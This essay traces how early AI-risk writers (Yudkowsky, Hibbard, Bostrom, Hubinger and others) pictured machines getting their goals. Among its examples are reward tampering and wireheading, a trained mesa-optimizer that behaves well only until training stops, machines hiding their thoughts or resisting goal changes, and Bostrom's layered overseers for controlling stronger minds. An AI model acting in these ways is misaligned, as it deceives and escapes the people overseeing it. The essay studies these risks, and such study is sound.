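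He scorned people who wanted to give a machine ten commandments or four great moral principles. He argued that human psychology has hundreds of drives, and that even if ten rules somehow captured ten of them, the machine would ignore the rest. He imagined people screaming as it protected them from harm at the expense of their freedom. He also thought programmers had no right to more say in the future than anyone else, and called them "ordinary shmucks".

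Yudkowsky did not expect that disaster. He thought anyone foolish enough to propose such a list would almost certainly fail to install it, and would instead create a machine that filled the solar system with something pointless. Pinker's story of a machine that faithfully carries out a badly chosen goal is much closer to the case Yudkowsky called improbable than to the one he expected. Yudkowsky's examples of the likelier failure include the tiny smiley faces, a goal the machine acquires in training.

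The proposal still leaves programmers with very exact work. Yudkowsky's list of what Friendly AI requires includes keeping a "well-specified abstract invariant" in place while the machine changes its own goal system, and the programmers must choose that invariant. Critics can fairly object that this needs more control over the inside of a machine than anyone has over a trained network, but not that Yudkowsky wanted to write down humanity's values. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later reference article, recommends the proposal only to builders who are "extremely confident" that they can align a machine to complicated targets. This recommendation is for a future that may not arrive and doesn't predict what most builders would do.

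### Two genies

The burning-building story in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* has a more obviously programmed goal. A man tries to save his mother with the Outcome Pump, a device containing a tiny time machine that keeps resetting time until a suitable outcome occurs. The user sets the chance of a reset for each outcome. If he sets it at 99% for heads and 1% for tails, a fair coin will come up tails 99 times out of 100. The man selects his mother's body with a photograph and pattern-matching software, then makes a reset less likely the further she gets from the centre of the building.

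The Pump also has an Emergency Regret Button and is set to reset almost any future in which the user presses it. After the explosion the man reaches for the button, but a burning beam falls on him first. If he had ruled out explosions in advance, his mother might have fallen from a window and broken her neck. He could keep adding exceptions and still miss something, because he wants her healthy, unafraid and in touch with her family, and would give up only some things to get this. Yudkowsky concludes, "There is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality."

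In his 2024 note, Yudkowsky added that if he had been writing about what AIs can't do, he would have used an AI as the central example. The lesson was that human values are complex in the technical sense that even their shortest full description would be long.

The original text supports him on the main point, because he wrote there that a safe genie would need to share all of the user's standards of judgment. The Outcome Pump is therefore an illustration, and its lesson also applies to a trained machine if training leaves out something people value. But the story is persuasive in large part because a man has to enter every exception by hand, whereas a machine that learns from examples may pick up a long description without anyone writing it. That makes some omissions less likely, as Grace observed about drawn and photographed faces.

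In *My Naturalistic Awakening*, a 2008 post, Yudkowsky recalled that a device similar to the Pump, in an unfinished science-fiction story, had helped him see intelligence as a process that steers the future into a narrow range of outcomes. He pictured a model linking actions to outcomes, with a utility function over the outcomes, and wrote that one could "[p]ut in the corresponding utility function" and the result could steer the future anywhere. This is mainly a claim about what is possible, but the model does include a place where someone could put the goal. A commenter named Roko objected that the theory is simple but not all minds work this way, and Yudkowsky agreed that people do not.

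The Golem Genie in Muehlhauser and Helm's 2012 chapter is better evidence for the critics. An unstoppable genie announces that it will return in fifty years and ask for a consistent set of moral principles, which it will then enforce throughout the universe. If nobody has an answer ready, it will adopt the first logically coherent moral theory it hears. Nobody can change its mind afterwards. The genie is immensely powerful and so literal that it ignores common sense.

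Muehlhauser and Helm use the genie to test moral theories. If it is told to maximize pleasure, the genie fills the universe with tiny minds that repeat one perfect experience. A genie told to minimize suffering could painlessly kill everyone, since the dead do not suffer. One told to satisfy people's desires could rewire them to want only to lie on the ground. Adding rules does not help much. A machine will look for ways around rules that are separate from its goals, and rules inside its goals need definitions of words such as "harm" and "human".

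Used this way, the genie is an explanatory device. But Muehlhauser and Helm also wrote that a superintelligent machine would be like it, and that common sense would not guide how such a machine pursued its goals. That prediction about real machines supports the charge of literalism. Their examples support it less than the name "literalness" suggests. In one, programmers define pleasure as a "gloss" that certain parts of the brain add to sensations, and the machine uses drugs or surgery to add as much of it as it can. The fault there is in the programmers' definition, since the machine interprets its goal correctly.

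Like Yudkowsky in 2004, they recommended working out what people would want under better conditions. They suggested that researchers might extract a person's underlying preferences from the part of the brain that plans ahead, not the parts that act from habit. They wanted an explicit goal but did not want programmers to invent its content.

### What the authors expected other builders to do

The critics' best argument from these texts is the inference that people who planned to write goal systems probably expected other builders to write them too, because plans usually reflect beliefs about what technology will be like. *Creating Friendly AI* gives this some support. Yudkowsky wrote that "Any real-world AI will employ goal-oriented cognition", which forecasts something close to coherence. He also advised commercial AI projects to state the machine's goals in a form it could examine, and he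 hoped to hire a "Friendship Evangelist" to help them. This advice would not much help a project whose programmers could not find or edit the machine's goals.

Yudkowsky's main precedent, Eurisko, supports the same conclusion. The computer scientist Douglas Lenat wrote this program to invent new rules of thumb and rate their worth. One of its rules earned a nearly perfect rating by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever the program found something valuable. Lenat could work out what the rule was doing, and he protected part of the code from changes by the program. Yudkowsky said that Eurisko arguably marked the beginning of self-improving AI. Someone who starts from this example may well expect later machines to have readable goals too, although no person wrote the rule that inflated its own rating.

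The usual reply is that the institute's writers urged explicit design because they feared the alternatives. Yudkowsky's 2004 essay lists several easy ways to wipe out humanity, including trying designs until a few work, without necessarily understanding why, and combining them. He thought more computing power would help people who searched blindly but would not help anyone build a Friendly machine. He described the blind searchers as dabblers who were each unlikely to succeed, but numerous. In 2001 he had already argued against breeding AIs by mutation and selection, and had told designers to prepare for a machine that could hide its thoughts from them. Muehlhauser and Helm retold a story about a neural network that seemed to have learned to spot tanks in a forest but had learned to tell sunny days from cloudy ones. They concluded that goal systems "must be explicit to be safe".

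This reply seems right about the 2004 essay, where explicit design is the remedy and builders who don't understand their own machines are the danger. It is weaker for 2001, when Yudkowsky discussed evolved AI mainly in case someone tried it and doubted that the method was efficient. It is weaker still for Muehlhauser and Helm, who had in mind a future machine with a utility function that assigned value to states of the world. They said in a footnote that they did not mean the reinforcement-learning agents of their day, which might tamper with their own reward and might never become superintelligent because they do not model themselves. Muehlhauser and Helm were cautious and were partly just limiting the scope of a short chapter, but of these four texts theirs comes closest to forecasting that the dangerous machine would have a goal someone had specified.

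The reply also leaves the institute's remedy open to Karnofsky's criticism. If builders can't write or read a machine's goals, a plan to do so will not protect anyone, even if there are good reasons to want one.

The critics' description fits the two genie stories better than the two serious proposals. All four texts assume a fairly coherent agent, but only the Golem Genie has literalism as a defining trait.

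| Claim | *Creating Friendly AI*, 2001 (proposal) | *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, 2004 (proposal) | Outcome Pump, 2007 (device of exposition) | Golem Genie, 2012 (device of exposition, with a forecast attached) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authorship | In part: programmers write the architecture and teach the content | Of the procedure, but not of the values | Yes, by the user | Yes, people supply the principles |
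| Singleness | One supergoal with many parts | No, it draws on everyone's wishes | Nearly: distance, plus the Regret Button | No, it accepts any consistent set |
| Fixity | No, the machine expects corrections | No, though some abstract property must last | Yes, once the user presses Enter | Yes, permanently |
| Explicitness | Of the architecture; the content only in part | Of the procedure | Yes | Yes |
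| Literalism | No, the design is meant to prevent it | No | No, it has no wording to interpret | Yes, by definition |
| Coherence | Yes | Yes for the machine, but not for people | Yes | Yes |

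## Yudkowsky on trained and evolved goals

While Yudkowsky was working out how programmers should build a machine's goals, he was also arguing with people who wanted machines to learn their goals from examples. His main opponent was Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, and they argued on and off from at least 2003 until 2008. The dispute is among the best evidence against the critics, because the machine in Yudkowsky's smiley-face scenario learned its goal from examples.

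### Learning what happiness looks like

Hibbard (2001), in *Super-intelligent Machines*, explained why he did not want to control machines with laws like the ones Isaac Asimov wrote for his fictional robots. Laws are always ambiguous, he argued, and he worried about "a super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes". He thought that constraining a machine with laws would fail for the same reason that building intelligence out of hand-written rules had failed. He wanted to give machines emotions instead, above all an unconditional love for all people, and to let these emotions guide what the machines learned. His plan had three parts:

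1. Build fairly simple machines that learn to recognize happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language.
2. Hard-wire the result into more complex machines as their innate values, so that human happiness reinforces whatever they did to produce it.
3. Have those machines learn to predict future happiness, and perhaps health and wealth, and use the predictions as values too.

Byrnes worked out nearly the same design for LeCun's machine 22 years later, with a network that learns to recognise joy and is then frozen. Hibbard saw some of the dangers. He warned against reducing the machine's values to a single number, such as average happiness, because that might reward the machine for actions that led to the deaths of unhappy people. He also thought it very dangerous to give the machine any interests of its own.

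Yudkowsky objected to Hibbard's plan in May 2003 on SL4, a mailing list about advanced AI. Hibbard's reply quotes him as writing that "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins" would satisfy such a machine. Yudkowsky argued that the plan would appear to work as long as the machine lacked the power to replace people with mannequins, or calculated that it would lose a fight with them.

Hibbard answered that any intelligent mind would build a rich model of human happiness that included family, freedom, food and a worthwhile job. A baby loves its mother at first for warmth and milk, and later for much more. He said the sound of happiness in his wife's voice was a simple value of this kind for him, and that he had never thought of replacing her with "a doll and a tape recording". But Hibbard presumably cared about his wife in other ways too, while his machine would have had only the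 signs of happiness to guide it. It would learn from a better model of the world both what usually makes people smile and how to produce smiles without people.

Yudkowsky (2008) used smiley faces instead of mannequins in "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", a chapter he had circulated in draft in 2006. He asked whether Hibbard's network would put a tiny picture of a smiley face in the same class as a smiling human face, and whether a superintelligence with that network would fill the galaxy with such pictures. The mannequins were the better example because Hibbard's plan also relied on voices and body language, which a picture lacks.

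In the chapter, Yudkowsky gave this as an example of technical failure, in which a machine doesn't do what its builders think it will. He also worried about philosophical failure, in which the builders succeed in making the wrong thing. The critics' example of an engineer who chooses one bad objective and gets exactly that is closer to philosophical failure.

### The tank story

In the chapter, Yudkowsky supported his objection with the tank story that Muehlhauser and Helm later retold, and he used it again in his August 2008 essay *Magical Categories*. In the essay's version, the US Army wanted a neural network that could spot camouflaged tanks. Researchers took 100 photographs of tanks among trees and 100 of trees alone. They trained the network on half of each set, and it classified all the remaining photographs correctly, but it did no better than chance in the Pentagon's own tests. The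 researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

The researchers in the story did test the network on photographs it had not seen, but those photographs had the same flaw, so the test did not expose the problem. Yudkowsky drew the lesson that success in training guarantees nothing once the real cases differ from the training cases in any way. He called this problem "unpatchable", meaning that it had deep solutions but no quick fixes.

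The events in the tank story probably never happened. Yudkowsky wrote that he had never found an original source and that the story "might or might not be fact". The essayist Gwern spent years looking for one and collected the results in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*. The versions differ in nearly every detail. In one, the network recognises the angle of the shadows, because the photographer took the pictures with tanks in the morning and the pictures without them in the afternoon. In another, told by the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, someone had developed the two rolls of film differently. A 1992 article, excerpted in *Detecting Tanks*, already called the story a legend. Gwern thinks that it probably began when Edward Fredkin asked a question about some early research at a conference in the 1960s, and that the researchers had in fact prepared their photographs properly.

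Gwern accepts that networks sometimes learn the wrong feature. A made-up example can illustrate that possibility, but it can't show how often it happens. Gwern also found that retellings of a popular companion story, about a network that told wolves from dogs by the snow, leave out that the researchers trained the network badly on purpose to see whether people would notice.

### Hibbard's complaint

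Hibbard read the draft chapter and made three objections. First, Yudkowsky had followed the quotation from Hibbard's column with the example of the army's neural network, although Hibbard had never proposed using a network like that. Second, Yudkowsky had assumed a poor version of the idea, since a superintelligence would surely recognise human expressions better than people do. Third, Yudkowsky had ignored a 2004 paper in which Hibbard replaced the hard-wired recognition with recognition that keeps learning, reinforced by people's agreement.

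In his reply, which Hibbard kept with the rest of their correspondence, Yudkowsky said that the problem did not depend on the army's algorithm. A network the size of a galaxy, trained on the same photographs, would also have learned to recognize the weather. He also rejected the idea that a clever machine would notice the mistake and correct it. "The AI is not given the code, to look it over", he wrote, because the AI is the code. He argued that while the machine is weak, it can't make molecular smiley faces, so no one can teach it that they don't count. Once it can make them, the vast number of smiles it is producing far outweighs a trainer's frowns.

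A week later, in a message that Hibbard also kept, Yudkowsky distinguished between telling two things apart and sorting them as someone else would like. He agreed that a superintelligence could easily tell a smiley face from a person, but argued that the pictures alone do not settle whether both belong in the class of things to produce more of. He asked Hibbard to imagine researchers who wanted a weather detector but got a tank detector from the same photographs, and who would think that network stupid as well.

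In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky made the argument with numbers. A black-and-white image 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible images. A concept such as "smile" sorts every image into yes or no, so there are 2^(2^65,536) possible concepts. Each new labelled example rules out half of the remaining concepts, so no realistic number of examples could single out one of them. The machine learns a particular concept because its learning procedure favours some concepts over others, which he called its inductive bias. If it has seen only smiles, frowns, cats, a boat and a car, a concept that includes molecular smiley faces fits the examples just as well as one that leaves them out.

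Training examples do not cover some questions. Yudkowsky pointed out that photographs of living and dead people from ancient Greece could not teach a machine whether switching off someone's life support is killing, because no ancient Greek was ever on life support. He also thought Hibbard's plan would fail even if the machine had a perfect concept of a human smile, because a powerful machine would wire people's faces into permanent smiles and then start copying the faces.

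The argument shows that intelligence alone can't settle which concept the makers had in mind, but not that a learning procedure is likely to choose badly, because counting possible concepts doesn't tell us which ones the procedure favours. Hibbard made a related point when he wrote that people agree on most classifications, including whether a smiley face is a human being, and that a machine rewarded for agreeing with them would learn to do so. Yudkowsky thought this would only move the problem, since a machine that seeks agreement can build tiny speakers that say "Yes! Good job!" Hibbard had a reason to expect good classification in ordinary cases, but no answer for a machine that can manufacture unusual ones.

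Hibbard has the better case on fairness. He told Yudkowsky that he now rejected hard-wired values, and asked him to quote the newer paper. Yudkowsky offered a footnote but kept the old passage, because he thought it explained the idea more clearly and that the two proposals had the same flaw. Yudkowsky did apply a similar standard to himself, saying that people could legitimately quote *Creating Friendly AI* as an example of what not to do if they made clear that he had moved on. He could not think offhand of any specific positive proposal in it that he still considered correct, except perhaps a standard result about the value of information.

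### What the exchange shows about his expectations

Hibbard questioned whether this machine could exist. Yudkowsky had told him in 2006 that reinforcement learning was "not, in fact, adequate to intelligence". Hibbard replied that, if so, the machine's friendliness was moot, since a machine that isn't intelligent is no threat. In *Reply to AIRisk* (Hibbard, 2006), he added that Yudkowsky's objection confused reinforcement learning with one particular kind of network. Hibbard used the term for any system that has values and learns how to satisfy them, and said that Yudkowsky made the same distinction between a machine's motives and its methods.

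The smiling-face machine gets its goal from training, but the goal sits in a separate part, and the machine's other abilities could come from anywhere. In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky mocks a similar plan to train a network on good and bad things and attach it to an expected utility maximizer. He also mocks the idea of making a chess player by running a neural network over winning and losing games, and says that people in the 1950s believed AI might be that simple. The chess example is less convincing after AlphaGo, although that program used search as well as trained networks. Yudkowsky clearly knew that a machine could learn its goal, but he doesn't seem to have expected that people would train nearly the whole machine.

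An earlier use of the example supports this reading. In a 2004 chat log on the SL4 list, Yudkowsky describes a mathematical property that leads a young AI to make people smile by making them happy. Someone has to specify that property, and the example involves no network or photographs. He was concerned with goals that look right only while the machine is weak, and training was one of several ways to end up with such a goal. In *Magical Categories*, he concluded that a solution would have to go beyond both human-labeled examples and human-written definitions.

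### Evolution as a designer

Hibbard had mentioned that evolution is a case of reinforcement learning, with survival and reproduction as the reward, to show how much the method could achieve. In several essays from late 2007, including "Thou Art Godshatter" and "Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers", Yudkowsky pointed out that natural selection favours whatever spreads genes, yet it produced people who want sugar, sex, friendship and much else, but mostly do not want to spread their genes. Someone who uses contraception is acting on desires that selection produced while preventing the reproduction they were selected for. This may be the clearest early example of a goal that nobody designed, since selection had no intentions and what it selected for never became the goal of the minds it produced. However, the essays are mainly about why human values are so complicated, and a reader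 could finish them without applying the lesson to training a machine.

Wei Dai, another member of the SL4 list, had made that application four years earlier. In a message of 31 December 2003, later republished as *My 2003 Post on the Evolutionary Argument for AI Misalignment*, he asked why people are not "faithful servants of our genes". He noted that whole societies had fallen below replacement fertility despite unprecedented wealth. In his analogy, brains were supposed to stay friendly to the genes that built them but apparently had not, and he wondered what people could learn from this before building a friendly intelligence of their own.

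Dai's explanation differs from the one in Yudkowsky's 2007 essays. Dai blamed parasitic memes, ideas that spread from mind to mind at the genes' expense. That suggests a mind whose aims change after it is built, under influences its maker failed to keep out. In Yudkowsky's version, the aims never matched the selection pressure, but the mismatch mattered little until people could invent things like contraception. The republished message comes with a recollection from someone who heard about "inner" and "outer" alignment at a MIRI workshop and thought, "oh this is new". If people close to MIRI found the distinction new, the evolution analogy had probably not yet become a standard account of how machines would get their goals.

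### Optimization daemons

The analogy became an explicit warning about AI in Arbital's *Optimization daemons*, an article that LessWrong Wiki's *Optimization daemons* dates to "probably" 2016. An optimization daemon is an optimizer, with goals of its own, that arises inside a system under strong optimization. The article describes how this happened with people:

1. Natural selection optimized DNA for building organisms that copied it.
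2. In one case the pressure was strong enough that the DNA came to specify brains, which could pursue goals by planning.
3. At first, pursuing those goals went along with reproducing, which is why selection favoured the brains.
4. Further selection produced brains that shared ideas with one another. Their abilities then grew so fast, and changed their circumstances so much, that pursuing the same goals no longer reliably spread their genes.

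In the article's AI example, a machine that already has general intelligence heavily optimizes some system inside itself, and a daemon emerges there and takes over. The daemon wants to maximize something that used to correlate with the amount of available memory. The article also argues that although people turned out kinder than natural selection, this gives no reason to expect a daemon inside a machine to be kind.

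To prevent daemons, at least one of these conditions should hold wherever any optimization takes place:

- The optimization is too weak to produce a daemon, and people can know this reliably.
- The thing under optimization is too limited to contain one. The example is a network with three layers, no feedback loops and fewer than a trillion neurons, which would "probably" be safe however hard anyone optimized it.
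- The AI understands optimization and daemons well enough to avoid creating other reasoning systems by accident.
- The AI creates only subagents that share all its goals and safety properties, including its shutdown button.

The Arbital article is often the best text to cite for the claim that the risk writers foresaw goals arising from training, but it doesn't fully support that claim. It appeared after deep learning had become the leading approach to AI, so it can't show what anyone expected in 2001 or 2008. Its conditions about what the AI understands and which subagents it creates presuppose a capable AI that can already take precautions, and the article never states that this AI will itself be a product of training. It also describes the systems of its day as too weak to produce daemons, though it adds that nobody could be sure. Jessica Taylor, then at MIRI, wrote two more posts on daemons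 in 2017. Their titles are questions about "ideal" and "maximally efficient" agents, which are also very different from a network in training.

On the other hand, the opening claim is completely general. A strong enough optimization process can turn whatever it works on into an optimizer, and training a network is such a process. The human example also starts with no intelligence, like a network that starts as random numbers. Anyone who accepted the article's argument and also expected people to train general intelligence from scratch would have had to worry about that training. The article describes the mechanism but doesn't predict that technology would develop in a way that made it the main danger.

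### Risks from Learned Optimization

"Risks from Learned Optimization" (2019), by Evan Hubinger and four co-authors, replaced the word "daemon" with "mesa-optimizer", from a Greek word used in the paper as the opposite of "meta". The paper calls the training procedure the base optimizer. It searches for a network that scores well on the base objective, which people choose. A trained network is a mesa-optimizer if it also works by searching for options that score well on some objective. Nobody directly chooses this second objective, which the paper calls the mesa-objective.

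Optimizing something doesn't always make it an optimizer. People have optimized bottle caps to keep water in bottles, but a bottle cap doesn't search for anything. A trained system that does search may have learned the wrong goal, like the robot vacuum that covers its bin sensor. Hubinger and his colleagues imagine a cleaning robot whose goal is to sweep dusty floors as many times as possible, so it scatters the dust when it can and sweeps it up again.

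"Risks from Learned Optimization" divides the problem of getting the right goal into two parts. Outer alignment means making the base objective match what the programmers want, and inner alignment means making the mesa-objective match the base objective. In these terms, Yudkowsky's smiling-face machine has an outer alignment problem, because its makers trained the recogniser and then installed it as the objective, which the machine pursues. The robot that scatters dust, by contrast, could have a perfectly good base objective. Wiener's war machine also fails because of the score people gave it, so the learned goals in the older writing were often closer to badly chosen objectives than they look.

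The most worrying case in the paper is a mesa-optimizer that behaves well only because it is in training. It would need a goal that extends beyond the current round of training, some understanding that training will change it if it misbehaves, and an expectation that this threat will eventually end. Yudkowsky's 2003 machine, which waits until it can win, has a similar strategy. In the 2019 paper, however, the training procedure itself produces the deceptive system. Hubinger and his colleagues did not claim to know how likely any of this was, and they left open when training produces optimizers.

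| Claim | Smiling-face machine, 2003 to 2008 | People as products of evolution, 2003 and 2007 | Optimization daemon, about 2016 | Mesa-optimizer, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authorship | Of the examples and labels, but not of the learned concept | No | No | Of the base objective only |
| Singleness | Nearly: signs of happiness | No, many desires | In the example, yes | Not required |
| Fixity | Yes, in the hard-wired version | No in Dai's account, since memes change people's aims | Not stated | No, training can change it |
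| Explicitness | Yes, in a separate learned part | No | Not stated | Yes, by definition |
| Literalism | No | No | No | No |
| Coherence | Yes | In part | Yes, it plans toward its goals | Yes, to the extent that it searches by one objective |

The entry for explicitness in the last column reflects how Hubinger and his colleagues defined an optimizer, as a system that contains an explicit representation of its objective. A mesa-optimizer therefore has one, even though its makers didn't write it and may be unable to find it. A trained network could behave as if it had a goal without storing one anywhere, but it would then fall outside their definition. They therefore dropped the assumption that programmers write the machine's goal, but kept the assumption that the dangerous machine has an objective inside it and searches for ways to achieve it.

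## Bostrom's list of ways a machine could get its goals

*Superintelligence* came out in 2014, after Yudkowsky's exchange with Hibbard and before the articles on daemons and mesa-optimizers. Both sides of the dispute can find support in it. Bostrom describes a programmer trying to define happiness in code, but he thinks the attempt is hopeless and spends most of a chapter on other ways to give a machine values.

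He had approached the subject two years earlier, in "The Superintelligent Will", by asking how anyone could predict what a superintelligent machine would want. Bostrom gave three grounds for prediction:

1. **Design competence.** If the designers can build a machine that stably pursues a goal they set, it will pursue that goal. Someone who knows who the designers are and what they want can then predict something about the machine before it exists.
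2. **Inheritance.** A digital mind made from a particular human brain might keep that person's motives, although the copying or later enhancement could corrupt them.
3. **Convergent instrumental reasons.** Even someone who knows nothing about the machine's final goal can expect it to seek whatever is useful for almost any goal.

Designers choose the goal only in the case of design competence, and Bostrom describes what would follow if they succeeded without claiming that they would. *Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2014) repeats the three grounds almost word for word and adds that a superintelligence might discover instrumental reasons that people have never thought of, which would make its behavior harder to predict.

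The list shows that Bostrom did not think every machine's goal had to come from a programmer. But it covers ways to predict a machine's behaviour, and a machine could also get a goal in a way that doesn't help anyone predict what it will do. If training gave a machine a goal that no designer chose and that didn't come from a human template, only instrumental convergence would help predict its behaviour.

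### Eight ways to load a value

The chapter on acquiring values starts with a problem of timing. While a machine is unintelligent, it may be unable to represent anything that people care about. Once it is superintelligent, it may resist anyone who tries to change its goals. Its makers also can't list what it should do in every situation, because anything much more complicated than tic-tac-toe has too many situations. They need a rule that covers cases nobody foresaw, and Bostrom's main example of such a rule is a utility function. He discusses eight methods:

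| Method | What supplies the goal | Bostrom's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit representation | Programmers, who write out the whole goal | Possible for goals that limit a machine's ambitions, hopeless for human values |
| Evolutionary selection | A search that keeps the candidates that pass a test | Less promising, and morally dangerous |
| Reinforcement learning | A reward signal | Unpromising |
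| Value accretion | Experience, together with built-in dispositions to acquire values | Possible in principle, but perhaps hard to do precisely |
| Motivational scaffolding | Programmers, who replace a temporary goal with a lasting one | Too early to tell, perhaps very promising |
| Value learning | Evidence about human values, plus a written criterion for interpreting it | Potentially the best solution, if anyone can make it work |
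| Emulation modulation | A copied human brain, with adjustments | Unclear whether the adjustments could be precise enough |
| Institution design | The motives of many component minds and the way they are organized | Worth exploring |

Explicit representation is the method the critics have in mind. Bostrom imagines a programmer who wants a machine to promote happiness and so needs a utility function that rates each possible world by how much happiness it contains. Programming languages have no built-in term for happiness, and defining it through other human ideas, such as enjoying the potential of human nature, only leaves more terms to define. This is why a definition has to "bottom out" in the machine's programming language, in the words Davis quoted in his review.

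On the next page, however, Bostrom concludes that writing out a complete human value this way "appears to be hopelessly out of reach", and asks what else people might try. So the passage is good evidence that he took hand-written goals seriously, but he was explaining why that option fails. *Superintelligence 20*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, likewise lists "hand-code desirable values" as one method among several.

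Bostrom is just as doubtful about writing rules. Isaac Asimov's first law of robotics forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, to let one come to harm. If this means that the robot must minimize the chance of harm to anyone, the other laws never come into play, because some available action will always change that chance by a tiny amount. The law also doesn't specify how to weigh a large risk to a few people against a small risk to many. LeCun later compared designing a machine's guardrails to writing laws, a comparison Bostrom had already considered and found discouraging. Legal systems developed by trial and error, legislators can revise them, and judges and juries use common sense to ignore absurd readings, whereas the rules for a superintelligence would have to be right the first time.

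In evolutionary selection, programmers don't write the machine's goal. A program generates many candidate minds, tests them, discards those that score poorly and makes variations on the rest. But the winner may pass the test in a way nobody expected. Researchers once used such a search to design an oscillator (a circuit that produces a regular signal) without a capacitor, which had seemed necessary. The search found a circuit that used the tracks on its board as an aerial, picked up signals from nearby computers and amplified them. In another experiment, researchers bred flour beetles for smaller populations. The beetles became less fertile and developed more slowly, but they also ate one another more often. Bostrom also objects on moral grounds that evolving human-like minds could mean creating and destroying huge numbers of beings that suffer.

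In reinforcement learning, a program might learn to play backgammon by gradually improving its estimates of how good each position is. Bostrom says such a program learns which positions are useful, while its final goal, insofar as it has one, is always to maximize future reward. He therefore expects a sufficiently intelligent machine to take control of the reward signal, which he calls wireheading. Wireheading would not make the machine harmless, since the machine could always use more resources to protect the signal from interruption.

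Bostrom assumes here that the training score becomes the machine's goal. Training might instead give the robot vacuum in the earlier example the goal of a clean floor or a lit "bin full" light, and then it would have no reason to tamper with its score. The AI researcher Alex Turner later criticized Bostrom's treatment of reinforcement learning on similar grounds.

Value accretion is the method closest to the idea of an acquired goal. Bostrom suggests that people begin life with some simple preferences and a disposition to pick up others from experience. Human DNA builds a brain that forms the concepts of a person and of well-being over several years, instead of containing those concepts itself. Some innate mechanism then attaches value to them and not to, say, the concept of a flowerpot. A simpler example is a newly hatched chick, whose genes make it follow a suitable moving object that it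 sees on its first day but don't specify which object.

Bostrom doubts that engineers could copy the human mechanism for acquiring values, which took evolution a very long time to produce and probably suits only human brains. An artificial substitute might work, but a machine could switch it off to protect its current values from further change. The makers would have to let this happen after the machine had acquired the right values and before it acquired wrong ones. In the chapter's summary table, he warns that a bad approximation of the human mechanism may produce an AI that "generalizes differently than humans do and therefore acquires unintended final goals". This comes very close to the later worry that a trained machine could acquire a harmful goal that nobody wrote, without taking any instruction too literally. But he gives the point only one sentence and does not develop it.

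With motivational scaffolding, programmers give the young machine a simple temporary goal and replace it after the machine has formed better concepts. The temporary goal could include welcoming the programmers' guidance and keeping its workings easy for them to understand. The programmers might also limit the machine's strategic ability so that it can't outmanoeuvre them. But the machine might treat the temporary goal as final and resist having it replaced. Bostrom admits that by the time the machine has the necessary concepts, its design may be too opaque for anyone to edit.

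### The letter in the envelope

In value learning, the machine keeps the same final goal and learns what that goal requires. Bostrom imagines someone writing down a set of values, sealing the page in an envelope, and giving a machine the goal of realizing whatever values the page describes. The machine can guess the contents from what it knows about people. The writer is more likely to have asked for less suffering, or for higher returns to shareholders, than for every lake to be covered with plastic bags.

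In Bostrom's formal version, the machine chooses the action y that makes this sum as large as possible:

Σ[w] P(w | E, y) · Σ[U] U(w) · P(V(U) | w)

Here w is a way the world might turn out, and P(w | E, y) is its probability given the machine's evidence E and the action y. U is one of the utility functions that the letter might describe, and U(w) is that world's score under U. V(U) is the claim that U is the right utility function by a criterion the programmers supplied. The machine scores each possible world under every candidate utility function and gives more weight to the candidates it thinks are more likely to be right.

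Suppose the machine is 70% sure that the letter is a request for forests and 30% sure that it is a request for farmland. Planting trees on every farm would be worth 100 if the request is for forests and −100 if it is for farmland, so the expected value is 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 100 = 40. Opening the envelope first causes a short delay but lets the machine do the right thing in either case, for a value of 95, so it opens the envelope. Bostrom discusses Yudkowsky's external reference semantics, which works in much the same way, as an example of the approach.

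Programmers still have to write the criterion. If the criterion refers to the letter without specifying a time, the machine could replace the letter with one that makes easier demands. If the programmers define time by pointing at a clock, the machine could move the clock's hands. In practice there would be no letter, and the machine would have to work out people's values from something like their brains. The criterion would also have to keep its meaning while the machine's whole understanding of the world changed.

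Bostrom describes a proposal by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, which Bostrom calls "half-baked", that would have programmers write a goal exactly without putting any of their own values into it. The goal would be whatever utility function a particular person would choose after working in a simulated room with an unlimited computer. To specify the person, researchers would record gigabytes of data about how he or she responds to things, and define the person as the simplest mathematical model that fits the data. Nobody would have to find that model, because the machine could start making estimates from the definition alone.

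### Copied brains and internal police

Emulation modulation applies only to copied brains, which already have human motives. Their makers might adjust those motives with the software equivalent of drugs. Experiments on such minds would raise ethical problems, and Bostrom worries that the resulting delays could lead people to enhance the minds before properly testing their goals.

Institution design means building a machine out of many smaller minds. Its behaviour would depend partly on how they were organized, just as a totalitarian state can survive even if every citizen hates it. Bostrom suggests trying each enhancement on a few of these minds while unenhanced ones check whether it has corrupted them. Layers of permanent overseers could then watch the rest, with each layer half the size of the one below it. Adding all the overseers would at most double the cost of running the minds at the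 bottom. Bostrom admits that the arrangement sounds like a labour camp, and finds it unclear whether weaker minds could keep control of stronger ones.

The eight methods show that Bostrom could imagine machines whose goals were not written by hand. They are weaker evidence of what he expected to happen, because they are options for a project that is trying to give its machine good values, and a careless project might use none of them.

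### Make us smile

Four chapters earlier, Bostrom gives the examples that sound most like Pinker's account. He calls it perverse instantiation when a superintelligence achieves its goal as the programmers defined it, but in a way they never intended. If the goal is "Make us smile", the machine paralyses people's faces into permanent smiles. If the programmers add that it must not interfere directly with facial muscles, it stimulates the part of the brain that controls them. If the goal is "Make us happy", it puts electrodes in the brain's pleasure centres, or copies people into computers and replays one ecstatic minute forever. A machine whose goal is to avoid a guilty conscience removes the part of itself that produces guilt.

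These examples strongly support the claim that classical AI-risk writing assumed hand-programmed goals. Programmers define every goal, and most of the goals fit into one short phrase. In the 2003 paper's version of the paperclip story, nobody asked for paperclips, but in *Superintelligence* an AI that manages a factory "is given the final goal of maximizing the manufacture of paperclips". Readers who know the story from the book have good reason to think it is about a badly chosen instruction.

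The examples support literalism less well. Bostrom considers the objection that a superintelligent machine would know this was not what people meant, and agrees that it might. But the machine's goal is to make people happy, "not to do what the programmers meant when they wrote the code". In the later chapter he says that a superintelligence "should easily develop" an understanding of human intentions, and that the difficulty is getting it to act on them. This reply, essentially the same as Bensinger's, answers Pinker's charge that the machine must be stupid, but it also confirms that Bostrom pictured someone writing the code.

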